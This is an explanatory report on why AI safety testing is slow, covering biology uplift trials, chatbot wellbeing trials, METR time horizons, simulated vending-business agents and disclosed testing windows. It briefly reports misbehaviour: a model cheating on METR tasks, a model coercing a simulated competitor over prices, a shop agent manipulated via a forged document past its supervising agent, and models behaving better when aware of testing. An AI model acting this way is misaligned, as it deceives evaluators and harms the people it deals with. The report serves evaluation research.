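| Plan for a catastrophic biological agent | 10 biologists, up to 16 hours each | No plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to work |
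| Expert red teaming | More than a dozen experts, time not published | Median rating of 2 out of 4 for the model's help |
| Virology questions with images | Automated | 57%, against an expert average of 22% |

In the protocol trial, people who used Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The groups were small, and only six people used the internet without the model.

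Even three days was long enough to affect the schedule. Anthropic ran the automated tests on several snapshots of the model, but ran the planning trials and red teaming on an earlier snapshot because they took longer. It then used automated scores to argue that the earlier snapshot was about as capable as the released model. The decision thus relied on a fast proxy to show that results from a slower one still applied. The sixteen hours also cover only the participants' working time, and Anthropic has not published how long recruitment and grading took.

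The protocol trial may not need human participants. When Anthropic had the model write protocols on its own, five attempts averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the average for biologists working with the model. If larger samples confirm this, a developer could run hundreds of attempts in parallel, though experts would still have to grade them or check an automatic grader.

Later cards show how much can depend on such tests. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known weapons but had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more biological risk than Mythos 5. External evaluators work under similar limits. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

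### Do the proxies predict laboratory performance?

Only the mid-2025 models have been tested in both the proxies and a large laboratory trial, and the proxies suggested that AI helps more than the trial found. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), people who planned with Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical errors. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours on computer-based problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. In the laboratory trial, the best estimate of the improvement from AI was a factor of 1.4.

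Being four times as accurate on questions is not the same as being four times as likely to complete an experiment, so these figures do not show that the proxies exaggerate by any particular amount. A single trial also can't show the benchmark score at which laboratory results would start to improve. At two trials a year, collecting five data points would take two years.

Expert judgement was a poor proxy for what novices would achieve. Before the results were known, the median virologist in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The actual figure was 5%. Red teamers judge the quality of a model's answers, but turning that judgement into a risk estimate requires guessing what users will do with the answers.

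Part of the gap may come from what the question sets leave out. If bad advice on computer work was a major reason for failure, an automated test of that work could have predicted those failures. Developers could therefore ask each new model the questions that the 2025 models got wrong, much as OpenAI replays old chats. This would take hours instead of weeks, but it would not show whether a beginner could carry out the advice.

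Existing question sets need such additions because many have become too easy. Epoch AI found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, concluded that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains are concentrated in hard tasks that, in theory, matter more for real risk. A newer set, described in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, has 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, which is closer to daily laboratory work.

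### Acting before the laboratory results

Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model, before the trial began. It acknowledged that planning trials are "imperfect proxies", but said it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Waiting for the published trial would have taken about nine months, and the answer would still have been unclear. Safeguards also take months to build, so METR argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

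Critics can reply that the proxies overstated how dangerous the mid-2025 models were. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, with eight people, had shown no sign that AI helped, although the tasks were basic and everyone did well. Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate work. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how often models answer biology questions that should be open to everyone, including some that border on risky topics. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of them in October 2026 and about 57% in early November.

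The trial only approximates what a malicious person could do, and it could overestimate or underestimate that person's ability. It supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and used a virus that is easier to make than most dangerous ones, all of which make novices look more capable than they would be on their own. It could also underestimate ability, because eight part-time weeks is a short time for a determined person and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), warns against relying on inexperience as a barrier. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

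The critics were probably right that the mid-2025 models helped novices less than the proxies suggested. That is weak grounds for relaxing the safeguards on late-2026 models, which score higher on the proxies and no longer make some of the errors that held the 2025 participants back. Unneeded safeguards are also easier to correct than missing ones. A company that controls access to its model can loosen the safeguards after a reassuring trial or tighten them after a worrying one. METR notes that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases, such as a model whose weights anyone can download. For those, a laboratory result that arrives after release is too late to change the decision.

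## A four-week trial of chatbot use and wellbeing

The speed of the biology trial depended on how fast cells grow and beginners learn. A trial that tests whether a chatbot makes people lonelier or more dependent on it has to run at the pace of the participants' daily lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment on this question by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved, so the trial is now mainly useful for its design.

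### Nine groups for 28 days

The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of task. One version used text, one spoke with an engaging personality, and one spoke in a more distant, professional manner. Each day, some participants got a personal topic, such as a treasured memory, others got a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything.

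The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (roughly, compulsive or unhealthy use). Participants also answered daily questions about their mood and weekly questions about their feelings towards the chatbot.

OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that, on average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks but also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions but can't show that chatbot use caused either change. For the same amount of use, people with either voice version reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people with text. But with longer use, the professional voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. These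 comparisons adjust for time spent chatting, which the version may have influenced, so random assignment doesn't fully protect them from bias.

The people who used the chatbot most fared worse on all four outcomes. But nobody assigned them to heavy use, and a person having a bad month may turn to a chatbot more often. Average use was only 5.32 minutes a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

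The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they missed any earlier change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If those who disliked the chatbot or felt worse were more likely to leave, the results overrepresent the people it suited, and recruiting more people in the same way would not correct that.

### Why more participants can't replace weeks

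Suppose two groups of $n$ people use different chatbots, and their scores on some scale have a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of $\sigma$. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With 500 people per group this is $0.063\sigma$, and with 2,000 it is half that. That precision applies only to the effect on the day of measurement.

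Detecting a difference of $\delta$ requires about $17.2\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people per group under the biology trial's statistical standards. The table applies this formula to three invented effects, measured in units of $\sigma$. The first grows by 0.01 a day. The second is absent for a week and then grows steadily to the same final size as the first. The third is a novelty effect that fades.

| Effect | Day 2 | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 28 | People per group to detect it on day 2 |
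|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 43,000 |
| Delayed growth | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.28 | No number is enough |
| Fading | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 220 |

On day 28, about 220 people per group would be enough to detect either of the growing effects. A two-day study with 86,000 people could detect the one that grows steadily, but the difference would be negligible, and researchers couldn't tell from it whether the effect would grow. In the third case, a small two-day study would find a clear effect, but that effect would almost vanish by the end of the month.

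Fitting the trial's 140 total minutes of required chatting into one afternoon would give participants no chance to turn down invitations for a month or to go back to the chatbot after each bad day. The questionnaires also limit how much the trial can be shortened. The scale that measured socialising covers relatives and friends whom people see or hear from at least once a month, so on day two the answers would mostly describe life before the study.

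### Effects that grew and effects that faded

Better evidence on the role of time comes from a pair of experiments by AISI and the University of Oxford. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking" (joking, claiming feelings and acting like a friend). They also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the model.

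The table gives differences between groups in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Early or single use | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model is | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding | 11 (first session) | 4 |
| Reliance on the model | Emotional and political topics | 7.2 (week one) | 10.1 |
| Willingness to confide in it | Emotional and political topics | 4.2 (week one) | 9.3 |
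| Intention to seek AI companionship | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding | 1.3 (single session) | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding | 0.9 (single session) | 4.9 |

A one-week study would have found about 70% of the final difference in reliance but less than half of the final difference in willingness to confide. After a single session, both differences were too small to distinguish from zero. A test based on first impressions would have overstated the appeal of the friendlier models almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on this kind of short-term preference.

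Within the first week, participants who talked to the relationship-seeking models saw them as more of a friend and less of a tool, and this difference then stayed about the same. A one-week trial would probably be long enough to measure it.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% of the four-week group did. Their odds were about twice those of people who had just finished their only session. The model's friendliness affected this choice only in the four-week group.

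The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because people were not randomly divided between them. The single-session group also answered the questions about companionship and consciousness about a month later, so an effect could have formed and faded in between. Over the four weeks, participants grew sadder that each week's conversations were ending. Most of that rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, so in an eight-week trial it might have come in week eight.

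Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the trial with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference did not appear after a single session.

Other studies don't settle how long a trial needs to be. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that, unlike the OpenAI trial, compared chatting with an AI companion to playing word games. The two groups, 183 people in total, did not differ in loneliness or social health. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, followed 149 people for five weeks. Active users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, according to the review of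 earlier work in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

The longest study lasted 12 months, and its results differed by measure. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant change, but feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later. The study was a survey without random assignment. Long studies can also lose many participants. Of the 2,149 people who took part in this one, 979 completed all four rounds, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

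These results don't show that effects level off at four weeks. A developer that ran such a trial before every release would add at least a month to its schedule, plus time for recruitment and ethics approval, and might still end the trial before the effects leveled off.

### What faster tests measure

Developers therefore test how the model behaves and infer what it might do to people. In OpenAI's mental health test, for example, a model simulates a difficult user. Software could take a simulated user through 28 daily conversations in about an hour, and could run thousands of simulated users in parallel. But any loneliness the simulated user reported would only be the simulating model's prediction of how a person would feel. Researchers could check the accuracy of such predictions by simulating the participants in a completed trial and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones, preferably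 using a trial whose results were not in the simulating model's training data. Neither of the two large trials included this check.

Long scripted conversations can show whether a model keeps its manner when users ask it to change. Kirk and colleagues had simulated users ask the model, midway through a conversation, to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. At its most extreme settings, their adjusted model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that had only written instructions about their manner shifted by about four points. A developer that relies on such instructions to keep a chatbot professional could find this weakness in an afternoon.

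Clinicians can judge whether a reply to a distressed user is sound, and a large panel can read many transcripts at once. Predicting how a month of sound replies will affect someone's friendships is much harder. Experts may predict this no better than the virologists in the biology trial, who greatly overestimated how well the novices would do.

Researchers have checked two automated measures against real people. One is a set of 25 classifiers that Phang and colleagues built to look for signs such as loneliness or pet names in conversations. Among about 400 ChatGPT users who also answered a survey, those who considered the chatbot a friend triggered the classifiers more often. The classifiers can therefore help find people who are already attached, but this doesn't show that they can predict who will become attached.

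The second measure is a model's relationship-seeking score. Kirk and colleagues used automatic graders to choose their adjustment, and 297 people then confirmed that stronger settings seemed friendlier. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting and was lower at the friendliest one, so a developer could not have predicted it correctly by assuming that it rises with friendliness.

A slow trial can make a fast measure like this more useful. The same team had an automatic grader score 100 models on 100 prompts each. On a scale where the friendliest version in the trial was 1 and attachment peaked at 0.5, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. A developer could score a new model this way within a day and use the trial's curve to estimate the likely effect on attachment. This assumes that results from short text chats with Llama 3.1, a fairly small open model, still hold for far more capable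 models that may also speak. Repeating the four-week trial every year or so with current models would test that assumption without delaying any release.

### Learning from users after release

Slow effects are worth studying after release partly because a trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 participants has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users when OpenAI published its study, so the same rate would mean over 40,000 people, and monitoring software might detect a pattern among them. Real use is also longer and heavier than what a trial is likely to ask of volunteers. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most of them but increased for a small minority,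 which an average would have hidden.

The obvious objection is that those 40,000 people are harmed while the evidence accumulates. In the AISI and Oxford trial, participants had consented, could press a button to end a session and alert the researchers, and were debriefed every week. Ordinary users have none of these protections. Phang and colleagues say that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. Releasing a new model to everyone can change users' experience just as much as an experiment, even though it is not formally one.

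Monitoring is also poor at establishing causes. OpenAI's researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the growing emotional use they saw. GPT-4o's flattery was discovered within days because users complained, but growing dependence may produce no complaints, since the people affected may like the product.

A standing panel of volunteers would address part of the objection. When a new model came out, the developer could move a random half of the panel to it and leave the others on the old one for a month. This would provide the comparison that monitoring lacks. The general release could go ahead in the meantime if the fast tests raised no concern and the developer had said in advance which panel results would make it change or withdraw the model. Ordinary users would bear the remaining risk during that month, and withdrawing the model might upset those who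 had become attached to it.

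## Tests of long autonomous tasks: METR's time horizons

A test in which an AI agent works alone on a long task can run as fast as the agent does, unlike a trial of how people use a chatbot. But evaluators also need to know how hard the task is, and they usually find out by paying skilled people to do it. That can take much longer than testing the model.

METR measures a model's ability at long autonomous tasks by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. They estimate that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

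### From timed people to a curve

For METR's original measurements, Kwa and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise as they attempted tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of software and AI research problems, along with 66 new, shorter tasks. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. When nobody has completed a task, staff estimate how long it would take.

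The model then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite at that point had about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. That makes about 1,840 pass-or-fail runs per model, which can all happen in parallel.

Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ the time horizon, the curve has the form

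$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

A company therefore can't count on a model with a 27-hour horizon to finish any given 27-hour job. With $k = 0.9$, a value chosen for illustration, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about six hours and 98% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. Some work is worth automating only at the 98% success rate.

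The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model needed much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

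### How long the model itself runs

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, uses the example of a 4-hour-50-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure does not measure how long the model worked. A model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or spend ten hours trying many approaches. The length of a testing window depends on the model's own running time.

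Each step of a run consists of generating text and waiting for a tool, such as a compiler, and the steps happen in sequence. If a run has $n$ steps, each with an average generation time $g$ and tool time $u$, it lasts about

$$T = n(g+u).$$

A run of 2,000 steps, each with five seconds of generation and five seconds of tool use, would take about five and a half hours. Chips that generate text twice as fast would cut this to just over four hours, but extra machines would not shorten it.

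In a much larger example, from mathematics, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that an internal model had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reported that the job took about 30 hours. The proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise in this way, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalising the same theorem by a more modern route.

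A mode that generates text 2.5 times faster would cut the 30 hours to 12 only if the model spent all of that time generating text. The model also had to wait for Lean to check its work, and faster generation doesn't shorten that wait. The table shows how the total time changes under different assumptions about the share spent on generation.

| Share of time spent generating text | Duration with generation 2.5 times faster | Duration if generation were instant |
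|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 hours | none |
| 75% | 16.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 50% | 21 hours | 15 hours |
| 25% | 25.5 hours | 22.5 hours |

If half the time is spent on tools, the faster mode saves nine hours instead of 18. A faster proof checker might then help an evaluator more than a faster model. Several copies of the model might also be able to split up a proof by working on separate lemmas (smaller results that the main one depends on). If they did so here, the 30 hours already include that saving, and the calculation applies to the longest series of lemmas that had to be proved one after another.

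Formalising this theorem takes people years, so the time a task takes people and the time it takes a model can probably differ by a factor of a hundred or more. This doesn't mean the model has a time horizon of years, because a time horizon summarises many attempts at many tasks. This was one success at one task, in a field where a computer can point out every mistake along the way.

Long runs also limit how often evaluators can learn from a result and try again. In a two-week window, an evaluator could fit in 336 one-hour runs in sequence but only 11 runs of 30 hours, even if staff worked through the night and needed no time to read the transcripts. This affects elicitation most, because someone who finds after 30 hours that the agent mismanaged its notes has to change the scaffold and wait another 30 hours to see whether the change helped. A crash in the last hour can ruin the whole run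 unless the software saves its progress. It is sensible to start many varied set-ups at once, but the evaluator then has to guess in advance which variations will be useful.

### A stock of tasks that models use up

Evaluators can write the tasks and time people doing them before the model exists. In principle, this removes the slowest part of the measurement from the testing window, but the tasks have quickly become too easy for new models.

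Human contractors could do most of METR's original tasks in eight hours or less. METR expanded the suite in late January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the larger version as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the expanded suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The estimates for strong models became very uncertain because there were so few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Running the model more often on the same tasks would barely narrow that interval, because there would still be too few long tasks.

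The same problem affected a pre-deployment evaluation in June. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly, but did not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR said it would need more hard, ready-to-use tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still thought the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on past trends, a little information from Anthropic and weaknesses that staff saw in the runs, such as misreading subtle instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success. It said a more confident assessment would take more time, evaluations and information.

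Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. A hundred specialists could do the work in four working days, if METR could find that many, while ten would need eight weeks.

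If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the requirement grows at the same rate. The figures in the following table are calculated from that growth rate and are not a forecast by METR. They start from 27 hours in November 2026 and assume eight-hour working days and a rate of about $310 an hour, which the million-dollar estimate implies.

| Date | Time horizon | Working days for one person to complete one such task | Hours for 100 completed attempts | Cost |
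|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 3.4 | 2,700 | $0.8 million |
| March 2027 | 54 hours | 6.8 | 5,400 | $1.7 million |
| Late June 2027 | 108 hours | 13.5 | 10,800 | $3.3 million |

These figures are for tasks at the horizon. To show that a model can't do something, evaluators need tasks much longer than the horizon. By late June 2027, a task four times as long as the horizon would take a person 54 working days, or almost 11 weeks. Four people working together would finish it sooner, but that wouldn't measure how long it takes one person. About two months later, on the same trend, a task four times as long as the horizon would take one person more than 3.6 months, so the horizon would double before evaluators finished timing one attempt.

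The trend may not continue, and people have found it hard to predict. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours falls inside that range, although it comes from different tasks. A team that started writing tasks in January would have needed to cover at least the whole range, and preferably lengths up to several times 40 hours.

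The alternative is to estimate human times without measuring them, which METR already does more often for long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less reliable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

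At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, so estimated times may be good enough to tell whether a new model is ahead of the last one or on trend. They are much weaker evidence that a model is below a fixed danger threshold. ErnestScribbler also raises a possible bias that the public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

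### Results that a program can't score

Building longer versions of the same tasks wouldn't solve every problem. METR has mostly used tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers train models heavily on that kind of work. The suite behind the November report therefore includes more open-ended tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, but they do worse elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

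People have to grade such tasks during the testing window. A program can grade a bug fix in seconds, but a researcher has to read a proposed evaluation and judge whether it would work. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 20 open-ended tasks and two people each spend an hour grading every attempt, the grading takes 320 hours, or four working days for ten graders. Training the graders on older models' work beforehand would help.

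Even when a program can check a task, someone may have to decide what counts as a pass. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on tasks, and its score depended far more on how people classified the runs than on how many runs there were. Metavert's summary reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

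There is also a dispute about what the benchmark figures imply for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates time horizons from a general index of model capability and compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds that the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because he did not use METR's own measurements. Staff may also give agents requests that nobody could complete. But a large gap is plausible, since benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to finish them, and office work often doesn't.

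A model that struggles with vague office requests is less likely to automate AI research soon, but it could still be dangerous at a task with an easily checked goal, such as breaking into a computer.

Evaluators have partly responded by relying less on their own tests. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task, derived from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Asking the developer is quick, and staff who have used a model for weeks know things that no short test would show, but the evaluator then depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. The full time-horizon measurement can come later. METR says its limited capacity sometimes delays its published figures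 until well after a model's release, and that it skips some models entirely.

### Simulated months

A time horizon describes tasks that have an end. Some agents are meant to run indefinitely, such as those that manage a shop or look after a company's servers, and their errors may build up over weeks. Evaluators have tried to compress those weeks by simulating them.

The best-known simulations come from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. In its Vending-Bench test, a model manages a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, while software calculates how many customers buy. When the model has nothing left to do, it advances the simulation to the next day. The paper that introduced the test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), found that some models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed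 in some runs. For example, a model might wrongly believe that an order had arrived, then get stuck in increasingly strange attempts to fix the problem.

A later version covers a full year and takes roughly 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If each message takes ten seconds, a simulated year takes between 8 and 17 hours. That fits easily into a testing window, and the evaluator can run many simulations at once.

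Anthropic has included these simulations in its system cards. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over the simulated year. In a variant where several models run competing businesses, Andon Labs saw an early version of Claude Mythos Preview make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threaten to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. A test with short, separate tasks would probably not have shown this, because the model needed time to make the competitor dependent on it.

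The simulated year is quick mainly because little happens in it, and the simulation can skip the hours when the agent is idle. The year averages between 8 and 16 messages a day. A coding agent that takes a step every ten seconds takes as many steps in one long working day as the vending agent does in a year. Running continuously for a real month, it would take about 260,000 steps. Simulating that month would also take a month, unless the model or its tools ran faster, because the agent would still have to take every step.

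Whether a compressed month reveals the same failures as a real one depends partly on what causes them. One possible cause is memory errors. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents keep notes, and a mistake in the notes can mislead them long afterwards. Such errors depend more on the number of steps and notes than on calendar time, so a simulation with enough activity should be able to reproduce them. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns and when the model reached its reading limit, which suggests that running out of room was not the main cause. Evaluators could also save time by giving a new model the notes that an older agent had built up over months of real work, but those notes would contain the older agent's mistakes, not the new model's.

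Tests with real customers are harder to shorten. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a day or so it insisted that it was a person who would make deliveries. There had been some warning of the last kind of failure, because models in the simulation had also become confused about their situation. There was much less warning about the discounts, because the simulation used equations to model customers and didn't include haggling. Evaluators can now add simulated customers who haggle, but people keep finding new approaches. When *The Wall Street Journal* later tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and used a forged document to get around a second agent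 that was supposed to keep the first one in check.

Another gap concerns interactions between agents, which increasingly work alongside one another. The number of pairs that might affect each other grows quickly, from 45 among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred. Adding agents to a simulation need not make it longer, as long as they act at the same time, but it is hard to know which combination to simulate. The copies of Anthropic's model that killed one another's processes did so because of a faulty set-up that nobody had planned as a test.

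Models may also notice that a simulated month isn't real. It would be fairly easy to recognise if customers never complained and the clock jumped forward on request. METR's *Progress Report* says that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and can behave better as a result. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy, but doesn't know whether they are feasible.

Real operation still seems necessary for agents that will run for months, particularly because the worst incidents that Anthropic's 24-hour test missed tended to come from long sessions on networked computers. A developer could start early by giving a checkpoint a low-stakes job while training continues, and could have a month of records by the time the final model is ready. The records would describe a slightly different model, but they would include real customers and real delays, and staff could turn any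 failures into short tests for the final version.

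## Testing windows disclosed in system cards, 2023 to 2026

External evaluators rarely get a month to test a model. Since 2023, developers and evaluators have disclosed some of their testing windows, usually in a sentence or two of a system card or an evaluator's report. The blogger miclchen collected these disclosures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it but advises readers to check the originals.

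Most of the table below comes from that list. Where only the start date of access is public, "up to" marks the number of days from that date to release, the longest the evaluator could have had for pre-release testing.

| Model | Evaluator | Access began | Length of access | Active work | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside experts | Recruiting from August 2022 | Not stated | Not stated | March 2023 |
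| Gemini 1.5 Pro | External testing groups | Not stated | "A number of weeks" | Not stated | February 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Outside red teamers | Early March 2024 | About 2.5 months | Continued until late June | 13 May 2024 |
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August 2024 | Up to 15 days | 12 days | 12 September 2024 |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | Up to 9 days | 6 days | 12 September 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | A week before release | 7 days | Not stated | 27 February 2025 |
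| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Not stated | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | Up to 28 days | Three weeks | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 22 September 2025 | Up to 7 days | Less than a week | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | Up to 15 days | Two weeks | 19 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 13 November 2025 | Up to 11 days | 8 days | 24 November 2025 |
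| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Not stated | One week | At least 2 to 3 days of red teaming | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | Up to 12 days | Not stated | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | 3 working days | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Not stated | One week | Not stated | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | Not stated | 8 days | April 2026 |

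The entries for Opus 4.6 match its system card. A copy of METR's post on Longterm Wiki confirms the one-week testing window for GPT-4.5, and Charnock and colleagues also report that AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Most of the other dates rest on miclchen's quotations from system cards and METR's reports, so some could be off by a few days. The list ends with GPT-5.5, so GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 have no rows.

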